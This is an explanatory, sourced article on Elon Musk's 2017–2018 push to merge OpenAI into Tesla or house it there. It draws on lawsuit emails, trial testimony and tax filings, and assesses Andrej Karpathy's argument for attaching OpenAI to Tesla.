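# Elon Musk's proposal to fold OpenAI into Tesla, 2017–2018

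## Why did OpenAI need a new source of money by late 2017?

Elon Musk, head of the electric-car maker Tesla and then co-chair of the AI laboratory OpenAI, pressed OpenAI's other founders between late 2017 and February 2018 to bring the laboratory into Tesla. The idea took several forms, all covered here by the term "Tesla proposal": a merger, a Tesla subsidiary, or a laboratory inside Tesla with OpenAI's founders on its staff. The other founders refused, Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and OpenAI later raised money from outside investors.

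Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that its leaders had broken a promise to keep it a charity. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. In March and December 2024, OpenAI published emails from its early years, choosing ones that helped its side, and the court case brought out more. A web compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, arranges both sets by date. OpenAI's commentary from 2024 and the trial testimony from 2026 need more caution than the emails, which were written at the time of the events, because by then everyone involved had a case to win.

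### The laboratory and the people

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, a charity that has no owners and relies on donations. Its founders wanted to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They also wanted a counterweight to Google, which owned DeepMind, then a leading AI laboratory, based in London. Sam Altman told Musk in May 2015 that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". OpenAI's application for tax exemption, quoted in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

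Musk and Altman were OpenAI's co-chairs. Altman's main job was at Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, handled much of the hiring, and Ilya Sutskever, who had come from Google, directed the research. Andrej Karpathy, one of the first researchers, had moved to Tesla by the time he wrote the best-known argument for the Tesla proposal.

Gold (2026), in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, describes Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, as a conduit between him and OpenAI's leaders. Many of the surviving notes on the 2017 talks are hers. Sources differ on when she joined OpenAI's board. The judge's January 2026 order, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes her as a board member when recounting the events of 2017. But the first tax filing that lists her as a director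 is for 2020, and she testified that she joined that year, according to Mint's *Shivon Zilis testimony exposes hidden dynamics inside the OpenAI-Musk feud*. In 2017 she was most likely just Musk's employee.

### Why the founders thought they needed billions

At first Sutskever thought that building AGI depended more on people than on machines. In February 2016 he told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of computers were well worth having but "play a less important role". By June 2017 he put more weight on computing. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and its performance kept rising as the team gave it more compute (the processing power used to train AI systems, and the chips and data centres that supply it). In an email of 12 June, released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Sutskever attributed 95 per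 cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

Sutskever reasoned, roughly, that a large cluster had once let a laboratory run more experiments at once but not finish a single large experiment faster, so a university group could still compete with Google. Then several research groups worked out how to use hundreds of chips together on one experiment, and could run experiments a hundred times larger than a single machine allowed in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had grown ten- to a hundredfold.

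On 12 July Sutskever added that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If a run takes longer, he argued, researchers lose track of what they were testing, and if it takes less, they use a bigger model. The compute available for about a week of training therefore limits what anyone can discover. He acknowledged that the field still lacked several key ideas for AGI, but he expected people to find them once they had enough hardware, much as physicists would make quick progress with a big enough particle accelerator.

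OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the graphics chips used to train most neural networks. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He wanted OpenAI to have 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that they would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. After that, hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year, though he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020 and get exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a start-up the founders were considering buying or merging with.

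The $10 billion in Sutskever's July email is a rough figure. He gave no calculation for it in the released text, and it covers only hardware. It is also an upper limit on the total, which makes it more modest than OpenAI's later account. OpenAI (2024) wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that it had realised in early 2017 that the mission would take "billions of dollars per year". Zilis's notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever in late August 2017 are probably a better guide to the near term. The two men expected the data centre alone to cost about $100 million, and Zilis thought a first round of between $200 million and $1 billion would satisfy them. On that evidence, the founders needed hundreds of millions of dollars fairly soon and billions later.

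### What the nonprofit had

OpenAI had $1 billion in pledges but received only a small fraction of it. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them in November 2015 that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. These figures fit the $133.2 million in contributions for 2016 to 2020 that OpenAI (2025) reported in a court motion.

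Sources differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported his lawyer's figure of about $45 million. The judge's order puts the total at about $38 million, including gifts of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent, which he kept paying until September 2020. The lower figure is safer because the judge presented it as undisputed.

But these are lifetime totals, and much of the money had not yet arrived in 2017. OpenAI's tax filings, on the *Openai Inc* page of ProPublica's charity database, list contributions of $13.8 million for 2016 and $33.2 million for 2017, about $47 million in total and less than a twentieth of the announced billion. OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017, about half of it on pay, and ended the year with net assets of $7.1 million, enough for about three months at that rate. Sutskever's 5,000 GPUs would have cost about 60 per cent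 as much as OpenAI spent that year, and he meant them only as a first step.

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with discounted compute in 2016. An initial draft of the terms offered $60 million worth over three years for $10 million. It was harder for OpenAI to save on pay, because Google, Facebook and DeepMind were bidding for the same few researchers. OpenAI's filing for 2016 lists $1.9 million in pay for Sutskever alone.

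As a charity, OpenAI could ask for more gifts, but it had no shares to sell and could not promise anyone a return. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he and Sutskever had been talking to had an appetite for donations, and a "very large appetite" for investments. OpenAI's existing donations were also fragile, because so much depended on Musk. His gifts of $5 million a quarter came to $20 million a year, equal to about 70 per cent of what OpenAI spent in 2017.

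### The failed talks on a for-profit OpenAI

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form for OpenAI, and on 21 July Brockman proposed moving to a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018. Musk called OpenAI's victory over top Dota players on 11 August "the triggering event", and about six weeks of bargaining followed. He wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the equity. A text message of 4 September described him as "fairly non-negotiable" on 50 to 60 per cent (OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis, *OpenAI Email Archives* to Brockman). On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", with the right to appoint four directors while the other founders appointed three, but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew. Two days later, on his instructions,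 his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation (a "B-corp" in the founders' emails), which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they could not accept terms that might leave one person in control of AGI. Nine minutes later Musk replied that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay.

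Musk and OpenAI still dispute whether his control would have been temporary. Musk testified in 2026 that new shareholders would have diluted his majority over time, as they had at Tesla (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). OpenAI says he gave no assurance of this.

It is also not quite clear when Musk's money stopped. Ortutay dates his contributions from December 2015 to May 2017, so the last quarterly gift would have come about four months before the email of 20 September, although he kept paying the rent. OpenAI says he withheld funding in the middle of the talks, and that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped in to cover salaries and operations. By either account, OpenAI went into the autumn without its largest regular donor.

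The others told Musk that they would carry on as a nonprofit, and on 22 September Zilis reported to him how much they thought it could raise. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. He said that Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI director who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a charity, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. Even the higher estimate would have paid for a data centre and perhaps a few years of growth, and it was far less than $10 billion.

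Brockman, at least, does not seem to have believed that donations would be enough. In private notes that came out in the lawsuit, he wrote after talking to Sutskever on 6 November 2017 that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", according to FindLaw's text of the order. He added that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie".

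## What did Musk propose, and when?

Brockman, Altman and Sutskever were already deciding how to answer Musk about Tesla when Brockman wrote those notes on 6 November 2017. Documents released in the lawsuit date the Tesla proposal to about October 2017, though accounts often begin with two emails that Musk sent on 31 January and 1 February 2018, which OpenAI published in 2024. The documents also make the proposal harder to define, because Musk and Zilis talked at different times about absorbing OpenAI, making it a subsidiary, and building a new laboratory at Tesla and hiring OpenAI's founders to run it.

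### Autumn 2017

Tesla also had a small part in the September talks. In their email of 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that if the founders bought the chip start-up Cerebras, they expected the purchase to go through Tesla, and they asked why OpenAI could not buy the company instead. They did not mention any plan to move OpenAI itself into Tesla.

The fullest account of the following weeks is OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published three months before the trial to answer one of Musk's filings. By this account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time, and signing an agreement not to recruit colleagues away. They never accepted. Zilis also told them that a B-corp with Musk was still possible, but not for another six to nine months, while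 he concentrated on producing Tesla's Model 3. A few weeks later, Musk told them that the failure of the for-profit had been a happy accident, because it could never have raised enough money. He then began arguing that the only way to achieve the mission was to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

Musk appears to have first proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla in late October 2017, the same month as Zilis's remark about "burying this in Tesla". OpenAI wrote its account eight years later, with a trial approaching, but Brockman's notes were written at the time and support its order of events.

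Musk's lawyers quoted only short extracts from the notes, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts, also with cuts. In one conversation, Altman suggested telling Musk that the others wanted to continue with OpenAI and that "if you wanna do inside tesla it's ok", but that they should reconsider if the two became rivals. Sutskever did not want Tesla to be the only strategy. Brockman wrote that they would have preferred the B-corp, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla". He ranked three options, none of which was joining Tesla: a B-corp with suitable control, a nonprofit with a lot of funding, and quitting to do their own thing.

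Brockman and the others seem to have thought that OpenAI might move into Tesla, or that Musk might start a competing laboratory there without them. In the notes, Brockman worried about what would happen "if he starts a competitor", and OpenAI says it expected Musk to do so whatever the others decided.

### The laboratory announcement and the seat on Tesla's board

The plan for a Tesla laboratory got as far as a draft announcement. In November 2017 Zilis wrote an email about a launch event at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference held each December, and included a set of questions and answers. She wrote that people who wanted to do large-scale AI research "don't currently think of Tesla", and that Musk wanted to change that by announcing that he intended to create "a world class AI lab". Bloomberg quoted the email in its report of the trial, which Business Standard carried as *Elon Musk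 weighed offering Sam Altman a Tesla board seat, jury told*. Zilis testified that the laboratory was under consideration but "never got legs". The lines Bloomberg quoted do not mention OpenAI, and Musk could have announced a Tesla laboratory without OpenAI's agreement.

Reporters who covered Zilis's testimony differ on whether Musk offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board as part of this plan. Lopatto (2026), in *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, wrote that he did. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026) reported only that he had considered it. The difference probably arose because Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Zilis whether she recalled that Musk had "offered or discussed offering" Altman a seat. Zilis answered "I do", which could confirm either. She also testified that "there was a time where that was on the table", around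 late 2017.

William Savitt, another of OpenAI's lawyers, told reporters outside the court that "documentary evidence" showed Musk trying to add Altman to Tesla's board to induce him to abandon OpenAI's mission and join Tesla. The testimony supports only the weaker claim that Musk considered giving Altman a seat in late 2017, and it is unclear whether he ever offered it. Musk could not have granted the seat alone, because a director of a listed company needs the votes of its board or its shareholders.

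What Zilis wrote in 2017 and 2018 is better evidence than her 2026 testimony. When Eddy asked whether Musk had kept trying in early 2018 to persuade his co-founders to join Tesla and pursue AGI there, Zilis said the idea would have been under discussion then, but she could not recall whether it had also come up in 2017. That question can be answered from her own email about the launch and Brockman's notes. Lopatto also observed that Zilis remembered several things at the trial that she had not remembered at her earlier sworn deposition, and that they tended to favour Musk.

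In one of those earlier emails, Zilis sent Musk a list of scenarios that she said she had drawn up to save him time. In three of them, Tesla would develop AGI. Tesla could make OpenAI a B-corp subsidiary, or it could hire Altman as the "anchor" of its own AI group, Tesla AI. Or Musk could "find a way to get Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Zilis thought Hassabis was amoral rather than immoral, and hoped that time with Musk would make him "think about humanity more". Lopatto reported the list without giving its date. The scenarios were an adviser's ideas, and the list alone is not evidence that Musk proposed any of them.

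### Two emails, a day apart

Musk does not seem to have pressed the Tesla proposal steadily through the winter. On New Year's Day 2018 Sutskever wrote to thank him, calling him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world", and Brockman sent a similar note. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of the trial exhibits, includes both. In mid-January, by OpenAI's account, Musk congratulated the others on a successful fundraise, backed a plan to sell a new digital token to the public (an initial coin offering, or ICO), and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. OpenAI has a reason to tell this story, because the ICO would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, and Musk's support for one would weaken his lawsuit. If it is true, for a few weeks he saw a way to fund OpenAI that did not involve Tesla.

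By the end of the month Musk had changed his mind. At 2:02 p.m. on 31 January he wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he would not support the ICO. He could think of only two ways forward, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and perhaps both at once. Expanding OpenAI would take a large increase in donations and "highly credible people" on its board, which he called very weak. He was unhappy with how the others had managed things. He said he would become much more involved if they fixed the problems. Otherwise he would cut his involvement to near zero and publicly reduce his association with OpenAI.

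In this email, Musk treated OpenAI and Tesla AI as separate organisations that could grow side by side, and he assumed that OpenAI would continue to rely on donations. He did not propose a merger, a subsidiary or a transfer of staff. He threatened to leave, but did not make staying conditional on a move to Tesla.

Brockman seems to have read it that way. He replied at 10:56 that night that the best future would come from "a major expansion of OpenAI", and he met Musk's conditions one by one. He described the donors and investors he had been talking to, suggested people for the board, and set out a plan to grow to 900 staff by the end of 2020. The parts of his reply that OpenAI left unredacted do not mention Tesla.

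Musk also forwarded the exchange to Karpathy, who replied that OpenAI's most promising option was to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", a business whose steady profits would pay for the research. On 1 February Musk sent this reply to Sutskever and Brockman and said it was exactly right. "Tesla is the only path that could even hope to hold ...", he wrote, though he thought the odds were small even with Tesla. In about a day he had gone from two paths to one, siding with Karpathy when he presumably had Brockman's argument as well.

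OpenAI later combined the two emails. The timeline in its December 2024 post says Musk told the others in January 2018 that OpenAI was sure to fail "unless we merged into Tesla". He did predict certain failure in his 31 January email, but that email doesn't include the condition about Tesla, and the alternative he gave there included a bigger OpenAI. The line is roughly fair as a summary of what he thought by 1 February, or of what OpenAI says he had argued in the autumn.

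OpenAI (2025) stated in its counterclaims against Musk that he proposed to absorb OpenAI into Tesla "in late 2017 and again in early 2018", which matches the other evidence on dates. Its lawyers quoted his email of 31 January to show that he thought OpenAI was doomed without the move, but they replaced the part where he named the two paths with an ellipsis. They also described the Tesla proposal as a "for-profit pivot" that would use "Tesla as its cash cow". Both phrases are Karpathy's, but he used "for-profit pivot" to mean a different plan, in which OpenAI would build and sell its own product, and he thought that would take too long.

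### February 2018

The subsidiary idea was still under discussion in February, when Zilis texted Altman about "a B Corp subsidiary of Tesla". The text is stronger evidence than her private list of scenarios because she was Musk's go-between with the other founders, but the wording is hers, not Musk's. Her testimony is better evidence that the idea was his. Techzine's *Musk wanted Tesla to acquire OpenAI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, reports that she told the court Musk had proposed making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had refused. She added that many structures were under discussion at the time. Her account is more believable because it was awkward for a witness close to Musk to give. Altman also testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026),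 but he had more to gain from saying so.

Later that month Musk told the others on a video call that he was leaving OpenAI's board. In a text conversation that seems to date from just afterwards, Zilis asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI to keep information flowing. He said yes and added that he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. He also wrote that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force if I focus on Tesla AI".

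Accounts differ on whether that last text is from 2017 or February 2018. The Verge gives February 2018, which fits the content. Zilis described Sutskever as "visibly devastated" after Musk left the video meeting, and her question about whether to "begin to disassociate" from OpenAI makes little sense unless Musk was leaving. In 2017 he was still bargaining for control of the company. The line about Tesla AI would have been a threat if he had sent it during those negotiations, but in February 2018 it was more of a prediction, made privately to an aide after he had lost the argument.

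In the same conversation, Zilis urged Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down and told him that he underrated his influence over Hassabis. Musk replied that he doubted he could slow him down "in a meaningful way", so he probably had little hope of hiring him.

On 20 February Musk held a farewell meeting with all OpenAI staff. By OpenAI's account, he told them to take whatever path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only way to get that much money. In its counterclaims OpenAI called his departure "noisy but relatively amicable". MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that Musk has since denied being "incensed" when he left the board. OpenAI's lawyers had used that word for his earlier reaction in September 2017, when the others refused him control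 of the for-profit.

Musk's own explanation, given before any lawsuit, is close to OpenAI's version of the meeting. In November 2018 he wrote to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could find the resources to be "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead". In the lines The Verge quotes, he did not mention trying to bring OpenAI along.

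### Who would have owned it, run it and paid for it?

The documents support at least three different arrangements, with a Hassabis variant that probably appeared only on Zilis's list. OpenAI's words for the proposal, however, suggest a single deal: "merge", "absorb" and "spin into Tesla".

| Version | Owner | Who would run it | Who would pay | What the public record leaves blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
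| Merger or "spin-in" | Tesla | Not stated; Musk was Tesla's chief executive | Tesla, with $1 billion at once and exponential growth after that, by OpenAI's account | The price, and what would happen to the charity |
| B-corp subsidiary | Tesla | Not stated | Not stated; presumably Tesla | Tesla's exact stake, the subsidiary's board, and its public purpose |
| Tesla laboratory with OpenAI's founders | Tesla | Altman as "anchor", with Brockman and Sutskever | Presumably Tesla | The budget, the founders' pay, and whether OpenAI would continue without them |
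| Tesla laboratory under Hassabis | Tesla | Hassabis | Presumably Tesla | Whether anyone approached him |

The versions would have treated the nonprofit differently. OpenAI had no shareholders for Tesla to buy out, so a merger would have needed some other way to move a charity's research, contracts and staff into a listed company, and nobody seems to have written one down. A laboratory at Tesla would have been much simpler, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have resigned and taken jobs there. The charity would still have existed, but without the people who made it valuable. A B-corp subsidiary falls between the two. It would have kept a public purpose in its charter, as the founders wanted, but a parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, and Musk ran Tesla.

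The idea of a Tesla AI laboratory has the most support in Musk's own words. He wrote about expanding Tesla AI on 31 January, about focusing on Tesla AI in February, and about making the attempt "through Tesla instead" in November 2018. In the published emails, he comes closest to proposing a merger when he approves Karpathy's phrase "attach to Tesla", which could mean ownership, a contract or something looser. The evidence that he asked for a full merger comes mostly from the other founders' accounts of what he told them, along with Zilis's testimony about a subsidiary. That evidence is decent, since people on both sides agree that he wanted OpenAI inside Tesla, but it does not show which legal form he had in mind, and he may not have chosen one.

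### The $1 billion budget

The only figure for the proposal comes from OpenAI. It wrote in its December 2024 post that, after the for-profit talks broke down, Musk proposed that OpenAI "spin into Tesla", where it would have "a billion dollar budget right away", increasing exponentially. OpenAI did not publish an email, text or note in which Musk made that promise, and the post gives no exact date for it.

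Brockman's notes contain something similar. They record Musk saying in November 2017 that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week, and asking whether Brockman had seen "that company's financials". Musk was describing how easily he could raise money rather than offering a budget, and he was comparing Tesla with a nonprofit that he thought would struggle to raise anything like $10 billion. OpenAI's later figure may have grown out of conversations like this one, or Musk may have made a separate, firmer promise that nobody wrote down.

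Taken at face value, the offer would have given OpenAI a budget of $1 billion, about 35 times what it spent in 2017. The founders thought they could use far less at first. In the same notes, Brockman put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at $150 million at most, and wrote that more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster" at that point. The budget's growth would have mattered more than its starting size, but OpenAI's account doesn't include a growth rate. If the budget had doubled every year, total spending would have passed the founders' figure of $10 billion in the fourth year. With growth of 10 per cent a year, which is also exponential, it would have done so in the eighth.

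### No published terms

Neither side appears to have released a term sheet, a valuation or any record of Tesla's directors discussing the proposal. OpenAI's counterclaims contain no price or terms, although its lawyers had good reason to include them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1* (2026) required the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. each day, but The Verge's list of exhibits, which runs to 1 May 2026, includes none of these documents. Zilis testified on 6 May, and press reports of her testimony do not mention any either.

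The same exhibits include paperwork for other deals. For the B-corp that Musk and the others discussed in September 2017, they contain a table of shareholdings, with 51.20 per cent for Musk and 11.01 per cent each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and the certificate for the company Musk had registered. For the for-profit company that OpenAI planned in 2018, they contain a term sheet that Altman emailed to Musk that August. Musk's team could produce documents quickly when he wanted a deal, so the lack of similar paperwork for Tesla probably means that the proposal never got beyond conversation, emails and Zilis's drafts. A private Tesla document could still exist, since the lawyers had to publish only what the court admitted.

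## How did Andrej Karpathy argue for Tesla?

Andrej Karpathy made the fullest surviving case for the Tesla proposal in a six-paragraph email he sent to Musk at 11:54 p.m. on 31 January 2018. That afternoon, Musk had told OpenAI's founders that they were on a path to certain failure. Five minutes later, he forwarded that message to Karpathy and asked, "What do you think makes sense?" About four hours after Karpathy replied, Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman with his endorsement.

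Karpathy had worked at both OpenAI and Tesla. According to OpenAI's 2026 account, he and three OpenAI colleagues, including Brockman and Sutskever, spent a lot of time in early 2017 improving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Musk then hired him to run Tesla's computer vision work. Musk wrote in an email that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", according to Lopatto and Robertson's (2026) live reports from the trial.

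By January 2018, Karpathy could judge the technical side better than almost anyone, but he was also answering his boss. He introduced the Tesla idea with "as I mentioned earlier", so he had raised it with Musk before. By OpenAI's account, Musk had been pressing it on the founders since autumn 2017. It is unclear whether Karpathy or Musk thought of it first. Either way, Karpathy's email is not much of an independent opinion on Musk's plan.

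### How the email became public

OpenAI published the email on 5 March 2024, in a post answering Musk's lawsuit, to support its statement that Musk had wanted either a merger with Tesla or full control. It blacked out the author's name, including in Musk's covering note. The post left visible his view that cutting-edge AI was expensive, but blacked out his figures for DeepMind, which followed the words "For example" in the opening paragraph. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, sdan (2024), posted a copy with the same gaps the next day.

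The figures came out in November 2024, when Musk's lawyers filed exhibits with their *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024). *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces the complete email from the court documents, including Karpathy's name and his estimates of what DeepMind cost. OpenAI gave no reason for cutting parts of the email from its post.

Jurors saw the email in late April 2026, when OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned Musk about it. Lopatto and Robertson summarised it as advice that "a for profit pivot" and attaching OpenAI to Tesla might be the best path. Their summary repeats the confusion in OpenAI's counterclaims, since Karpathy had argued against the pivot.

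Karpathy does not appear to have publicly commented on the email since. He left Tesla in 2022 and briefly rejoined OpenAI in 2023, according to Electrek (2025). In his announcement, quoted by Teslarati, he wrote that he was "very inspired by the impact of their work" but did not mention his old forecast.

### The argument in seven steps

Karpathy did not number his points, but he made them in roughly this order:

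1. Research at the cutting edge of AI is expensive, and Google can easily afford it.
2. Progress comes mainly from compute, data and infrastructure, and much less from new algorithms.
3. OpenAI's way of raising money cannot reach the scale it needs to compete seriously with Google.
4. A laboratory that cannot compete but still publishes its research may be helping Google for nothing.
5. OpenAI could become a for-profit company and attract a lot of investment, but building a product from scratch would draw attention away from research and take a long time, and the investors might push in the wrong directions.
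6. Other large companies, such as Apple and Amazon, would be a bad fit.
7. Tesla would be a good fit, because OpenAI could help it build self-driving cars and the sales could then pay for the research.

He ended by writing that he could not see anything else with the potential to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

Karpathy's points about cost, compute, donations and openness are reasons for OpenAI to find much more money from any source. His case for Tesla in particular rests on his claims about a new product, other companies and self-driving, for which he gave much less evidence.

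### What DeepMind cost

Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, excluding compute, and guessed that they might since have risen to about $0.5 billion a year as its team grew. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reported net income of about $20 billion for 2016, so $0.5 billion was roughly 2.5 per cent of its earnings. DeepMind's costs had already been deducted from that income, so Alphabet could have doubled the laboratory's budget and still earned more than $19 billion.

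DeepMind filed its 2016 accounts on 2 October 2017, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, so Karpathy could have checked his figure for that year. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported from those accounts that DeepMind lost £123.5 million on revenue of £40.2 million. That implies costs of about £164 million, or $215 million at Quartz's exchange rate, so Karpathy's figure was about 16 per cent too high. He was nearly right that DeepMind would be cheap for Google "even if DeepMind had no revenue of its own", since all its revenue came from other parts of Alphabet.

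His remark that the figure left out compute is harder to check. DeepMind's accounts include at least some of the cost, because it paid a £41.1 million management fee that covered, among other things, property and the running of its computer systems. But DeepMind also used Google's machines, and it is unclear how fully it paid for them. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program.

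In January 2018, Karpathy made a good guess about DeepMind's current spending. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* gives a 2017 loss of £302.2 million on revenue of £54.4 million, which implies costs of about £357 million. DeepMind reported administration expenses of £568 million for 2018. At the exchange rate Bloomberg used, these amounts are about $430 million and $690 million, and Karpathy's guess fell between them.

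The claim that frontier AI was expensive had good support. OpenAI's spending in 2017 was about a seventeenth of his estimate for DeepMind. But the same figures weaken the case that a rival needed a company like Google. If about half a billion dollars a year, plus computers, paid for one of the world's leading AI laboratories, many large companies could have afforded to back a rival.

Hardware would have added less to the cost than one might expect. Sutskever's budget for new GPUs came to at most about $2,700 each. At that price, the 100,000 he thought Google Brain had would have cost about $270 million. Companies may soon have had to pay more, because the chip maker Nvidia had changed its terms to push them from consumer chips to professional ones, as Zilis mentioned to Musk that March. Even so, the total is far below what "an 800B company" could spend, and Karpathy did not explain why OpenAI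 had to match Google's wealth rather than DeepMind's budget.

The best defense of Karpathy's argument is that budgets were growing very fast. DeepMind's costs more than doubled in 2017, and Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, so a backer who could cover the costs in 2018 might not have been able to in 2023.

### Compute and algorithms

Karpathy strongly suspected that a great deal of compute was necessary, and "possibly even" sufficient, for AGI. He reasoned that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, so the progress since then must have come mostly from elsewhere. He added that a new algorithm did little without scale, and that anyone could copy it almost at once if it was published.

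He gave no data for this, but by January 2018 there was decent evidence that compute was necessary. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later released, Sutskever had pointed to two recent results. Google had used about a hundred times the usual compute to search for a better design for a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), a search that normally takes up a lot of researchers' time. Facebook had trained a large image-recognition model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Sutskever also thought that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks were right, and that researchers had needed modern hardware to make them work.

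The idea that compute might be enough was a guess. Even Sutskever thought AGI still needed new ideas, though he expected better hardware to lead researchers to them.

Brockman's reply to Musk that evening also contained some evidence against Karpathy's view. He listed eight breakthroughs that practitioners admired, three of which came from graduate students. Two of these, the generative adversarial network and the variational autoencoder (both ways of training a network to produce new data such as images), were new ideas that did not depend on a huge computing cluster. The third, the image-recognition network AlexNet, fits Karpathy's view better because it was an old type of network running on faster chips.

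The case for more money needs only the weaker claim that AGI would take a lot of compute. But if ideas also mattered enough, a lab with unusually good researchers and a moderate budget might have had a chance. Karpathy was right about where the field was heading, but in 2018 he had little basis for saying how far scale alone would take it.

### Why open research might help Google

OpenAI's founders wanted it to be a counterweight to Google, and they deliberately published their work. Karpathy thought this openness could undermine that goal.

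If OpenAI publishes a better way to train a network, Google's engineers can quickly rebuild the method and run it on far more chips than OpenAI has. Google ends up with the stronger system and gets most of the benefit "for free" from a discovery OpenAI paid for.

Musk had already read a warning about openness in January 2016, when someone whose name is still blacked out wrote to him that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever summarised the article the person had sent as arguing that publishing everything could make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. Karpathy was worried about competition rather than safety, but in both arguments published ideas are most useful to whoever has the most compute.

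One problem with Karpathy's version is that copying works in both directions. He wrote that Google owned about a third of all AI research, but he gave no source, and the counts he had sent Musk earlier that day covered a single conference. If he was roughly right, OpenAI could read far more of Google's work than Google could read of OpenAI's. Karpathy might have replied that Google could do more with each paper, which is plausible but depends on how much scale matters.

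OpenAI could also have stopped publishing without joining anyone. Sutskever had told Musk in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as the founders got closer to building AI, and Musk had replied "Yup". Stopping would have had a drawback, since Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. But OpenAI was already moving that way. Two months after Karpathy's email, Altman sent Musk a draft charter in which OpenAI said it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

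Karpathy did not say whether the researchers would stop publishing once they were attached to Tesla. If they had kept publishing, they would have continued to help Google until Tesla could pay for research on a similar scale. The argument was a good reason for OpenAI to reconsider its openness, but it does not favour Tesla over any other backer.

### The case against investors, Apple and Amazon

Karpathy conceded that a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of investment with the team it had, a big concession because lack of money was the problem he was trying to solve. Brockman told Musk much the same thing that evening. But Karpathy objected that a new product would distract the researchers, that it would take a long time and might never catch up with Google, and that investors might apply the wrong kind of pressure.

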